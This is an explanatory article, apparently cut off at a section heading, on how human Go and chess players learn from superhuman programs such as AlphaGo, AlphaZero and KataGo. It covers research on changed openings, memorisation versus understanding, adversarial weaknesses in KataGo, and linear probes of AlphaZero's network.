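# Learning from AI systems that outperform human experts, with and without a reliable score

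## What it means to learn from a system that outperforms people

A superhuman AI system performs a task better than the best people, by an accepted measure such as game results. Chess programs reached that level in the late 1990s and Go programs in 2016, and researchers have since tried to turn what these systems have learned into knowledge that people can use. Move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, shows both the attraction and the difficulty of learning from these systems.

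AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played five games in Seoul in March 2016. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) reports that AlphaGo's moves surprised the expert commentators in the second game, on 10 March. According to Google Arts & Culture, move 37 went against all conventional teaching, and one commentator double-checked his screens for a mistake. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who had lost to an earlier AlphaGo and then advised its developers, was also puzzled at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how the move connected with the 18 black stones already on the board. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, and that this move changed his mind.

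AlphaGo won that game and the match, 4–1. Its only outputs were moves and numbers, so it could not explain move 37, and people worked out for themselves whatever they learned from the move.

Google put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. So a move's rarity doesn't by itself show that only a machine could find it, or even that it is a good move. A rough picture of how these programs work is needed to see where such figures come from and where a program's knowledge might be stored.

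### Networks, search and ratings

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before and computes a new list, called its activation. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) studies a chess network that receives a position as 7,616 numbers and has an activation of 16,384 numbers at layer 19. Training determined what those 16,384 numbers represent, without anyone assigning them meanings. If AlphaZero has knowledge that people lack, some of it should be in that activation.

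AlphaGo used a policy network to narrow down the moves worth considering and a value network to predict the chance of winning from a position, as Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* explains. DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on thousands of expert games, then had it play against versions of itself (self-play). The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of move 37 from self-play, since human games gave it no reason to rate the move highly. The post adds that self-play might never have explored moves of this kind, in which case AlphaGo would not have learned their worth. If so, a second AlphaGo with the same design and the same human games might not have learned to value such moves.

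AlphaZero, the successor behind most of the research on chess, dropped the human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules and a single network with two outputs:

(**p**, v) = f(s)

Here s is the position, **p** lists a probability for each possible move (the policy output), and v estimates the game's result (the value output), with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win.

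AlphaZero chooses moves by combining its network with a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation, the search favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the policy output rates as probable and that have led to good values so far. Each simulated sequence of moves is called a rollout. The search then produces its own distribution over moves, **π**, based on how often it visited each one.

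Training then pulls the network towards what the search and the finished games revealed. If z is the actual result, the training procedure adjusts the parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − **π**·log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the last keeps the parameters small. Training starts from random play, and each improved network guides the next search. McGrath and colleagues explain in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) that search makes each new batch of games slightly better than the batch on which the network trained. The network gradually learns to evaluate directly what the program at first had to calculate by searching.

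Match results measure its strength, and the usual unit is the Elo rating. The scale is arbitrary, so only differences between ratings carry meaning. A standard approximation, which FIDE, the international chess federation, printed in an older edition of its handbook, turns a lead of D points into an expected score per game:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. FIDE (2023) still uses a table to convert rating differences into scoring probabilities. The conversion also works in reverse. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Its score was therefore 0.64, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 rating points. Silver and colleagues caution that frequent draws in top-level chess compress the rating scale.

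Schut and colleagues use two versions of AlphaZero rated 75 Elo points apart. The Elo formula gives the stronger version an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.1875)), or about 0.61. Their earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives 0.68 for the same lead. That score would require a lead of about 131 points, so the preprint overstates the difference in strength.

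### What could pass from a machine to a person

A program may beat people for reasons of no use to them. Schut and colleagues distinguish three sources of superhuman ability: sheer computation, new ways of reasoning over ideas people already have, and knowledge people lack.

Early chess engines relied mainly on computation. The 2016 version of Stockfish evaluated positions using features that human experts had written and tuned, and it examined 70 million positions a second. A grandmaster can use the results of this search, for instance by memorising a line of play, but cannot acquire the engine's ability to search. A person could in principle learn new reasoning and new knowledge from a system, and Schut and colleagues call both "superhuman knowledge".

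AlphaZero is a better place than Stockfish to look for knowledge that people could learn. It examined only 80 thousand positions a second, nearly a thousand times fewer than Stockfish, and still won their match, so much of the difference must lie in how well its network picks out what to examine. But AlphaZero's play depends on search as well as the network, and no person can examine anywhere near 80 thousand positions a second. Some of the knowledge in the network may also be impossible to teach. A judgement that a position is good might rest on a weighted sum of 20,000 small features of the board, with weights that follow no simpler rule. People would lack that knowledge and have no way to learn it.

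Schut and colleagues draw two overlapping circles. H is what people know, including the concepts they use and the abilities those concepts support, and M is the same for machines. Most work on interpreting neural networks has covered only the overlap. H−M is what people know and machines don't. The paper gives a plausible example: human players exploit an opponent's shortage of time or energy, whereas AlphaZero trained only to find the best move. M−H is what machines know and people don't, and the paper's leading example is move 37.

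Once players had worked out the point of move 37, the idea began to move from M−H into the overlap between the two circles. The aim of the work is to move knowledge in this way. Which parts of M−H can be learned depends on the learner. Schut and colleagues draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what a learner can do alone and what they can do with help. They chose grandmasters as pupils because they guessed that some of AlphaZero's knowledge lies just inside that zone for the strongest players, and perhaps for nobody else.

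### What would count as success

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan set the far more ambitious goal of knowing everything that the best Go program knows about Go. He named KataGo as the best publicly available program. The knowledge had to apply to the current best program, so that understanding would have to keep pace with development. He picked Go because a Go program plans, so cataloguing the visual patterns that a network detects would not be enough to meet the challenge. The challenge drew more than a hundred comments, many of them about what "know" meant. Filan and the commenters proposed at least four tests, and a person could pass some while failing others.

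Playing as well as the program is an unreliable test of whether someone has learned what it knows. Someone might grasp every principle in the program and still lose because it also calculates more, as Filan granted. Equal strength also does not show equal knowledge. If the developers trained the same program again from a different random start, it would play about as well but choose different moves in many positions.

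Predicting the program's moves is a stricter test. Anyone who could predict them perfectly could play at least as well as the program by making the predicted moves. One reply proposed grading the predictions with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, where zero is perfect. It also noted that the rules would have to forbid running a second copy of the program or tracing its code by hand. Given enough time, a person tracing the code could predict every move without understanding any of them.

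Predicting a program's moves can also depend on knowledge that has little to do with playing Go well. When AlphaGo was comfortably ahead near the end of a game, it often made moves that gave up points, because it maximised its chance of winning rather than its margin of victory. Someone predicting AlphaGo's moves has to expect these, but a student of the game has no reason to copy them. KataGo, which gives the margin a small weight, does not make them.

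A third test is whether we can get correct answers to any question about the program's play. Filan's example was predicting, without trying it out, how the program would respond to an opponent who mirrors its moves. One commenter imagined a question-answering system that could explain any game, move or principle as the program understands it. This test looks more attainable, since no one has to hold everything in mind at once, but correct answers don't necessarily teach a player much. Chess endgame tables already list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, and a player can look up that a position is a win for White and be no better at endgames afterwards. The player also has to know what to ask, and before 10 March 2016 few people would have thought to ask about move 37.

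The last test is to write a new program that plays like the best one, without copying its parameters. If the new program only has to be equally strong, the test is too easy, because Silver and colleagues wrote a program that beat Stockfish and gave it no chess knowledge beyond the rules. One reply therefore added that the new program must do no training and that its author must do nothing equivalent while writing it. A person would then have to supply all of the program's Go knowledge and build a world-class program out of hand-written rules, and no one offered a reason to think that possible.

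Filan conceded much of this. He thought ten person-years might not be enough, and that finding a satisfactory definition of "know" was part of the challenge. The most practical suggestion in the discussion was to stop requiring completeness and ask whether the program's knowledge would fit into a one-year course for professional players.

Schut and colleagues adopt a similar standard. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, and they count something as a concept only if one agent can pass it to another and it then helps the other with a task. In their example, someone who has grasped the concept of a beak can find the beak on a bird they have never seen. In chess, the learner should choose better moves in new positions that call for the same concept. This standard allows partial success and does not require anyone to put the concept into words. It also rules out the lookup table and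 the pencil-and-paper copyist, because it tests what the learner can do unaided. But it does require a way to tell that the learner's new moves are better.

### Three jobs for a score

Here, a score is a measure of performance that does not depend on the system's or the learner's opinion. Game results are the clearest example, and they serve three separate purposes in research on chess and Go.

Game results show that the system is better. A commentator looking at move 37 could suspect a blunder or a deep idea, and expert opinion leaned towards a blunder. The match result gave people a reason to study the move instead of dismissing it. A 4–1 result is evidence that the program is strong overall, not that every move is good, and AlphaGo did lose the fourth game. Finer checks are easy to run in games, though. Silver and colleagues had AlphaZero and Stockfish play 100 games from each of the 12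 most popular human openings.

They also help researchers decide what to extract. A strong program differs from human players in many ways, and many of these differences, like AlphaGo's slack moves, are not worth learning. Schut and colleagues search for new concepts in positions where their two versions of AlphaZero prefer different moves, and the 75-point gap indicates which version is better to learn from, at least on average.

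Game results can also show whether the learner improved. The most direct evidence would be a rise in the learner's own rating, but ratings respond slowly. According to FIDE's older handbook, a rating under the smallest adjustment factor listed takes about 75 games to turn over. Schut and colleagues instead counted how often their grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in positions new to them. That count is quick to collect, but it is evidence of improvement only because match results had established that AlphaZero plays better than grandmasters. Without those results, a rise in agreement would show only that the grandmasters had learned to imitate AlphaZero.

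## Learning by studying the system's moves

Most players learn from a superhuman program by studying its moves, without looking inside its network. They play a game, load the record into an engine (a program for analysing positions) and go through it move by move. For each position, the engine lists a few candidate moves, estimates the chance of winning after each one and shows a likely continuation. Players look for the points where their chances dropped, test other moves to see the engine's replies, and then try to infer a principle that would have led them to the better choice.

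Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, has studied this way since 2017. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) quotes an interview in which he gave his rule of thumb that a drop in win probability from 60 to 40 per cent marks an error and a drop from 80 to 20 per cent a critical mistake. He added that replaying games and discussing the mistakes with other players had become almost meaningless, because the engine now shows which move was wrong.

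The engine does not explain why the move was wrong. Players have to work that out, and they may infer the wrong principle or just remember the move.

### How expert openings changed

The early 3-3 invasion in Go is a well-known case of a changed preference, in which experts choose a different option after exposure to a system. Many games begin with a stone on a corner's 4-4 point, on the fourth line from both nearby edges. The opponent can then take the corner by playing on the 3-3 point diagonally beneath that stone. The invader gets a small, safe territory, and the other player gets a wall facing the rest of the board. Teachers used to warn against invading early because a wall is most useful when the board is nearly empty. The programs that followed AlphaGo invaded within the first few moves, and professionals now do the same.

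Corner patterns in general, which Go players call joseki, changed in a similar way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview with David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project. Silver recalled that during its 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned without human games, rediscovered the joseki people play and then dropped some of them in favour of its own. He said that professionals studied the new joseki and made them the norm in top-level Go.

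Counts of professional games support him. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 70,000 games from 2003 to 2021 and recorded the first eight alternating moves in each corner. They compared games from before and after February 2017, when Leela became the first publicly available program to outplay the best professionals. The most popular pattern of the AI era had almost never appeared before then, but its share soon reached 18.7 per cent, while previously popular patterns quickly fell out of use.

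Professionals also began to play more alike. The four most common patterns together had accounted for 8 to 13 per cent of play for about fifteen years, and their share rose to 37 per cent. Choi and colleagues also calculated a concentration index, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If n patterns were equally popular, the index H would equal 1/n. H rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, as if professionals had gone from using 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

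The strongest players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8 per cent of those used by the top tenth of players and 52.6 per cent of those used by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that top players copy more of the new patterns because they can understand them better. That is possible, but top players may simply spend more time with engines, and a player who copied the patterns without understanding them would converge too.

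The best-known chess example is the advance of the rook's pawn, which starts at the edge of the board. *Game Changer*, Sadler's book on AlphaZero with Natasha Regan, has a chapter on using this advance to attack the king. AlphaZero would push the pawn close to the enemy king, where it restricted the king's movements for a long time. Strong players already knew the idea, but many now use it earlier and in more kinds of position. It is hard to say which program they learned this from, since other strong engines came to recommend similar advances.

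Players can change which moves they prefer without playing better. Openings go in and out of fashion, and a persuasive source can be wrong. Researchers therefore need some way to grade the new moves to tell whether play has improved.

### Whether the new moves are better

To measure whether a whole profession has improved, researchers have used engines to grade moves from different years against a fixed standard. Results of games between people cannot show this, because if all professionals improved equally, their results and ratings would stay the same.

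Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each position they had KataGo choose its own move, then compared the chance of winning after that move with the chance after the human's move:

decision quality = 100 − (KataGo's win rate − human's win rate)

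If KataGo calculates a 55 per cent chance of winning after its own choice and 51 per cent after the human's, the human's move scores 96, which is 100 minus the difference of four percentage points. By this measure, decision quality changed comparatively little from 1950 to 2016 and then rose sharply.

In a 2023 paper, Choi and colleagues measured the improvement in the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019, using Leela Zero, an open-source successor to Leela, to evaluate the moves. Before Leela's release in February 2017, the average professional move lowered the player's winning probability by 2.47 percentage points compared with the engine's best move. That loss then fell by 0.756 points, or about 30 per cent. Moves that lost 10 points or more became a third less frequent, and the largest mistake in a game shrank by 22 per cent. The gain was about 0.2 points in the first quarter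 after the release and grew by roughly 0.12 points each quarter, which is consistent with gradual learning.

In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, the competitive Go player TuesdayBornWhale (2025) concludes from Shin and colleagues' data that engines have had minimal impact on human performance. The gain per move is small, at 0.756 percentage points of winning probability, but each player makes 15 of the first 30 moves. If the gains simply added up, they would total about 11 points by the end of the opening. That seems too large to call minimal, although an opponent who had studied equally hard would cancel it out.

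This method is somewhat circular, because players learn from engines and then other engines grade their moves. A player who copied an engine's mistake could get a better grade for it. Engines beat professionals so consistently that this is unlikely to explain the average improvement, but an effect in game results as well would be reassuring.

Choi and colleagues compared players younger and older than the median age of 27 because they expected younger players to use engines more. The younger group's moves improved by about 0.2 points more than the older group's. Younger players also won 58.5 per cent of their games against older ones in 2017–2019, up from 53.1 per cent in 2015–2016. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated the gain at 2.4 percentage points.

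These results are suggestive at best. The younger players were gaining experience during those years while some of the older ones were past their peak, so the gap might have widened even without engines. The improvement in opening moves accounted for only about 19 per cent of the younger players' gain in winning chances.

### Whether engines caused the improvement

*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) used military service in South Korea as a natural experiment. Korean men have to serve for 18 to 24 months, and professional players in the army had little access to engines. The study measured the gap between each human move and Leela Zero's choice for 1.3 million moves from Korean professional games between January 2014 and March 2020. The gap shrank for players with access to engines and stayed fairly flat for those in the army.

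So the passage of time alone doesn't explain the first group's improvement. But serving players could enter at most one tournament a month and had less time for any kind of practice, which might account for part of the difference.

AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 gave professionals a set of remarkable moves to study, but their own moves hardly improved over the next year and a half. They improved more after the release of Leela Zero in October 2017. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players needed access to a system's "reasoning processes" and could not learn much from its actions alone.

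Leela Zero provided winning probabilities and likely continuations, which are "reasoning" only in a loose sense. AlphaGo's published games showed which moves it preferred in the positions that arose in those games. With Leela Zero, a player could set up any position, try the move that seemed natural and see how the engine countered it. Players had also had longer to absorb the new ideas by then, so the timing does not prove that this access made the difference.

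Professionals seem to have learned little from weaker programs. Choi and colleagues found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program well below professional strength. They contrast their results with Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka's research on about 20,000 chess players between 1970 and 2000. Chess computers of that period helped players weaker than the computers but not stronger ones. Stronger players could have used the computers for extra practice, so the results suggest that practice alone was not enough and that players benefited from facing a stronger opponent.

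### Memorising and understanding

This evidence could also mean that professionals have only memorised better moves. MIT Technology Review's February 2026 report on Go gives that reading some support. *Article* (towforce, 2026), a post on a computer-chess forum, quotes Lee Sedol from the report: "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art." According to the report, even Shin Jin-seo does not understand all of the engine's moves.

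Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that Shin Jin-seo's moves match AI's choices more than 37 per cent of the time. For comparison, about 40 per cent of all professional moves in the data from Shin and colleagues' 2023 paper matched KataGo's first choice, and most of those games took place before superhuman programs existed. The two percentages may not be comparable, because the paper's sample contained only the first 60 moves of each game and match rates also depend on the engine and how long it searches. Still, a player can match an engine's moves more than a third of the time without copying it, since some good moves are obvious.

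Shin and colleagues tested the memorisation hypothesis more directly. They removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice and found that the remaining moves had also improved after 2016. Players' replies improved too when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's choice. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though by move 21 about 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence of moves found in no earlier game in the database.

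These results count against the idea that players recite a single engine line and improve only until that line ends. They are less convincing against the kind of memorisation serious players do. Engines show several good moves, so a player may have memorised the second choice, or a different engine's first choice. Studying an opening usually includes learning how to answer common deviations. A game can also be new as a whole-board position even if each corner contains a familiar pattern.

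In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played an unusually long corner sequence from memory in the second game of a match against KataGo. According to IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, KataGo invaded at the 3-3 point and Shin steered the game into a long pattern that professionals call the "AlphaGo joseki". The pattern lasted until move 53, took about five minutes and settled a quarter of the board. A test that assumes no move after move 20 was memorized would misclassify most of that sequence.

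Novelty is also a poor guide to understanding. Shin and colleagues found that the first historically new move in a game tended to come earlier after 2016. Before then, these new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the difference was about 0.09 points. New moves therefore improved more than other moves but remained slightly worse on average. Despite the paper's title, Shin and colleagues leave open whether the increase in novelty caused the improvement.

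This finding and the loss of diversity in corner patterns can both be true, because the two measures count different things. A game that combines four fashionable corner patterns in an unusual order counts as novel by the first measure, even though its corner patterns are conventional.

### Where in the game the improvement appears

In their 2023 paper, Shin and colleagues reported improvement in players' first 60 moves, but they analysed no later moves. The paper therefore can't show whether, as sceptics often claim, all of the improvement occurs in those early moves, where players can repeat what they have memorised. Shin and colleagues chose the cut-off because their 2021 paper suggested that learning was concentrated early in the game.

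Shin and colleagues did follow games further in their 2021 paper. They found that the gap between human and engine moves had narrowed over each player's first 50 moves, or about the first 100 moves of the game counting both players. From each player's 51st move to their 140th, the results before and after the arrival of open-source engines overlapped. The claim about the first 60 moves therefore puts the boundary too early, but it is correct that the later part of the game showed no clear improvement.

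Choi and colleagues found a similar decline when they compared younger and older players. The younger players improved more than the older ones, by 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 points per move over the first 180. If the groups had differed only in the first 30 moves, the average difference over 180 would have been about 0.034 points (0.203 × 30/180). The rest of the difference amounts to roughly 0.02 points for each move after the 30th, about a tenth of the advantage in the first 30.

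We would expect this pattern if players had only memorised openings, but also if they understood their openings well, because engine advice is easiest to use there. The same corner position can arise in hundreds of games, so an afternoon spent studying it may be useful many times. A position at move 120 will almost certainly never occur again, so the player can benefit from the engine's advice about it only by extracting an idea that applies elsewhere. In a complicated fight, there may be no simple idea to find.

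Choi and colleagues offer another reason. Players can assess only a small fraction of the possibilities when the board is nearly empty, so they used to rely heavily on convention in the opening, which left more for an engine to correct.

The measure may also miss improvement later in the game. Once a player is far ahead, most sensible moves leave the chance of winning close to 100 per cent, so better endgame play barely changes the measure. Better openings could also have produced closer games, in which a mistake of the same size in points lowers the chance of winning by more. Future studies could check both possibilities by counting the points each move loses, since KataGo estimates the margin as well as the chance of winning.

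One result supports the sceptic's view. Choi and colleagues found that professionals now spend less time on standard opening patterns and more on later moves. The extra time should have improved their later play somewhat even if they had learned nothing about it from engines, but the 2021 data show no clear improvement.

### Using an engine without learning from it

The professionals in these studies could not consult an engine during their games. Many other players can, and they may overestimate what they learn. *We will happily disempower ourselves* (Collins, 2026) quotes Ashe Vazquez Nuñez's account of a Go school where students used engines during games they were supposed to play unaided. Few had an elaborate plan to cheat. They would get stuck on a difficult move and glance at the engine already running on a second monitor. Others wanted to avoid looking incompetent, and some played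 only moves that lost less than a set number of points by the engine's estimate.

The students said they remained in control and were still improving. Vazquez Nuñez thinks they were mistaken, and that people underestimate how lost they will be once the solution is no longer in front of them. Seeing the point of a move after the engine has shown it is much easier than finding the move unaided. A student who simply agrees with each suggestion practices understanding moves but gets very little practice at finding them.

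This is one teacher's account of one school, and it includes no measurement of what the students could do unaided. But it does show a weakness in asking learners whether they have understood. The students could honestly say that the engine's move now seemed natural to them, but that would be little evidence that they could have played it.

### A strong engine can still be wrong

Learners who assume an engine's moves are always correct also learn its mistakes, some of which are serious. In 2022 researchers trained a program to beat a fixed copy of the Go engine KataGo. The program won by steering the game towards positions that KataGo misjudged, even though human amateurs could beat the program itself.

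In the most successful method, the attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a loop. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo keeps rating its stones as safe until it is too late to save them, and their capture decides the game. A competent human who noticed the encirclement would usually see the danger much earlier.

The strategy was simple enough that a strong amateur could study it and then beat superhuman programs without a computer's help during play. People did learn something useful from a machine's moves in this case, but the machine was a weak player with one effective trick, and the lesson was about a weakness in another program.

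Developers have since trained KataGo on positions of this type, which made it more resistant to the original attack. Changes to a network's design have also blocked particular attacks, but researchers then trained new adversaries that found other ways to win. The weakness remains but is harder to exploit, so a player who memorised the original method may find that it fails against some current versions.

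KataGo's errors about large rings of stones don't make it a poor teacher of ordinary Go. Such rings are rare in professional games, so the errors would hardly affect the studies that use engines as graders. But match results mostly reflect common positions, so a learner exploring unusual ones has less reason to trust the engine. Surprising recommendations are also most likely to come up in those unusual positions.

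### When the game leaves studied lines

The July 2026 match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo shows what can happen when an AI plays a move its opponent hasn't prepared for. Shin started with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. In the first game, KataGo answered in one corner with an unusual approach from three spaces away. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin thought the move might have been a one-point mistake, but that it made a month of preparation useless. He lost his lead in a fight and later resigned.

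In the second game, he followed the long memorised pattern, then had to find his own moves, and won by 4.5 points. In the third, KataGo tried yet another corner strategy, and this time he responded calmly and won by 11.5 points, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The professional Park Jung-sang said that without ten years of learning from AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult.

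Park may be right, but we can't know how Shin Jin-seo would have done in the match if he had never used an engine. Three games are also too few to show much, and Shin said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. His loss in the first game doesn't show that he lacked understanding, since KataGo also calculates far more than any person can.

Comparing players with their own earlier performance would be more informative. Researchers could take positions in which an opponent has just made a reasonable but rare move, then measure how much the reply lowers the player's probability of winning. Shin and colleagues measured replies to all moves that differed from KataGo's choice, including common ones that players might have prepared for. If replies to rare moves had improved as much as replies to common ones, memorisation would be a much less plausible explanation.

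Players who understand a move should also know when to avoid it. A teacher could test this by showing a student several positions where an early 3-3 invasion looks possible, but where a nearby stone makes it bad in some of them. A student who has only copied the invasion will tend to play it everywhere, while one who understands it should be able to choose correctly and predict which change to the board would reverse the choice. The Go school's experience shows why the student would have to commit to an answer before seeing the engine's.

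A player who disagreed with the engine and turned out to be right would provide especially good evidence. Move 102 of Shin Jin-seo's second game may look like an example. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes how he cut KataGo's large central group in two, even though KataGo calculated that fighting gave him a lower chance of winning. The cut secured his advantage. But a player can win after an inferior move, so we would need to analyse the position much more deeply, or play it out many times, before concluding that his judgment of the move was better than KataGo's evaluation.

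## Using probes to find human concepts inside a network

A program's moves give only indirect evidence of the knowledge behind them. Researchers who have the network can examine its activations, and they usually start with a probe, a simple model that learns to predict a labelled property of a position, such as whether the king is in check, from the activation at one layer. Probes can only detect concepts people already have, so they are a poor tool for discovery, but they do test whether human concepts apply to the network at all. If AlphaZero, which never saw a human game, represented nothing that a chess player would recognise, people would have little hope of learning from its activations.

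### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether AlphaZero's network represents the fact that the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. We collect many positions and label each one 1 if a capture is available and 0 if not. A short program can do this, since the rules of chess settle the answer. We then run every position through the network and record the 16,384 numbers in the activation at one layer. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

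g(**z**) = σ(**w**·**z** + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here **z** is the activation, **w** is the list of weights and b is a constant. To fit the probe, we leave the network unchanged and choose the weights and the constant that minimise

(1/N) Σ (g(**z**ₙ) − cₙ)² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

The first term is the average squared difference between the probe's prediction and the correct label cₙ over N positions. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every non-zero weight. Most weights end up at zero, so the probe uses relatively few activations and is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training positions.

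Suppose a layer has only three numbers, and fitting gives weights of 1.5, 0 and −0.5 and a constant of −1. An activation of (2, 0.5, 3) gives a total of 3 + 0 − 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.62, the probe predicts that a capture is available. An activation of (0.2, 4, 1) gives a total of −1.2 and a probability of about 0.23, so the probe predicts no capture.

Next we test the probe on positions that weren't used to fit it. We can rescale its accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. If half the positions contain a capture and the probe is right 90 per cent of the time, it scores 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. For concepts with a numerical value, such as piece mobility, the probe omits σ and the usual measure is r². An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average.

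The 0.8 means little without comparisons. A probe on the raw input might already score 0.4, in which case the network's layers account for only the improvement from 0.4 to 0.8. The board already determines whether a capture is available, so the network can't add information about the queen and can only put it into a form that a weighted sum can use. A probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0, and a higher score would mean the test is flawed. An untrained network is also a useful comparison, because passing the board through random weights can make some properties easier to predict.

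### Human concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues used this method in the 2022 journal version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They probed all 20 layers of the network, in copies saved during a million training steps. Their concepts included the parts of Stockfish 8's evaluation function, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats. They also programmed 116 of their own, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. The positions came from 100,000 human games.

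For many concepts, the probes scored poorly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved rapidly. In later copies of the network, scores typically rose through the early layers and levelled off by about layer 10. The 2021 preprint reports that probes could predict even Stockfish's overall score for a position fairly well, with an r² above 0.75 after ten layers from 64,000 steps onwards.

Other concepts followed different patterns. From the first layer to the last, the probes became steadily better at predicting whether the opponent threatened checkmate on the next move, which suggests that the network represents some consequences of the opponent's possible replies. Scores for Stockfish's "imbalance" concept, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side, peaked in an early layer and then fell. The network may use this information and then discard it, or later layers may encode it in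 a form that a linear probe can't read. A researcher who probed only the last layer might wrongly conclude that the network never represented it.

McGrath and colleagues also examined the largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because its search follows exchanges further. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero's network has to anticipate some of these captures itself.

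The researchers also tried to predict AlphaZero's value output from the concepts, to see how they related to the network's judgements. After 128,000 of AlphaZero's training steps, a model that used only piece counts gave the pieces roughly their textbook values. In a model with broader concepts, material became important early, while king safety, threats and mobility gained substantial weight only from about 32,000 steps. Imbalance contributed almost nothing to the prediction, although AlphaZero's early layers represented it.

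Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, provided a check that did not rely on Stockfish's definitions. Before seeing the other results, he studied games between copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the copy from 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, and that later copies improved mainly in king safety and in judging which attacks would work. This matches the order in the value model, though many chess players would have guessed that order without seeing any games.

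Kramnik also suspected that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. To test this, he chose ten sharp openings and ten quiet ones, and the researchers had copies of AlphaZero play 1,000 games from each set. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained an estimated 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. The differences fit Kramnik's suspicion, but they are small, and the researchers treat them as circumstantial evidence in the preprint.

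Kramnik's knowledge of openings also helped in interpreting the network's choices. In the Ruy Lopez, a very old opening, Black can choose the Berlin defence, which Kramnik championed, or a traditional pawn move. Many experts now consider them equally good. In two of four training runs, the network gave the Berlin a probability of about 90 per cent. In the other two, it gave the Berlin less than 8 per cent and strongly favoured the pawn move. Someone who studied only one of these networks might have taken its choice as evidence that one move was better, when the choice depended on chance differences between training runs.

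McGrath and colleagues also tried a method that needed no labels. In each layer, AlphaZero's activation contains 256 numbers for each square, and they approximated these as a sum of 36 recurring patterns, or factors. Some were easy to recognise. One tracked possible diagonal moves, and another appeared to count how many enemy pieces could reach each square. But they could not explain most factors in the later layers.

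### Choices that affect the result

Researchers need to probe several layers, as the imbalance concept shows, and they need enough examples. McGrath and colleagues balanced positive and negative cases for each yes-or-no concept, and even the rarest concept had 50,363 training positions. They could get that many because programs supplied the labels. Very few projects could get grandmasters to label that many positions for a concept that no one can program.

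A sparse linear probe can miss a concept that is present in the network. If the network marks a vulnerable queen with an activation at the queen's square, the sparsity penalty may leave the probe with weights only for the squares where queens are most often in danger, in which case it will miss the same danger elsewhere. Schut and colleagues note a similar limitation in their own search for concepts, which covered only linear, sparse vectors.

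A flexible probe, by contrast, can succeed even when the network doesn't represent the concept. With enough capacity and data, the probe could calculate from the raw board whether the queen is in danger, so its success would be weak evidence about the network.

Any probe can also detect a property that often accompanies the intended one. In AlphaZero's first layer, one activation responded to a pattern of pieces near the centre, but it also correlated with rooks on their starting squares, because the pattern occurs mostly in openings. If most examples of a concept came from openings, a probe might learn to recognise openings instead. Testing on held-out positions from the same collection would not reveal the mistake, because they would contain the same correlation.

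### Testing whether the network uses the information

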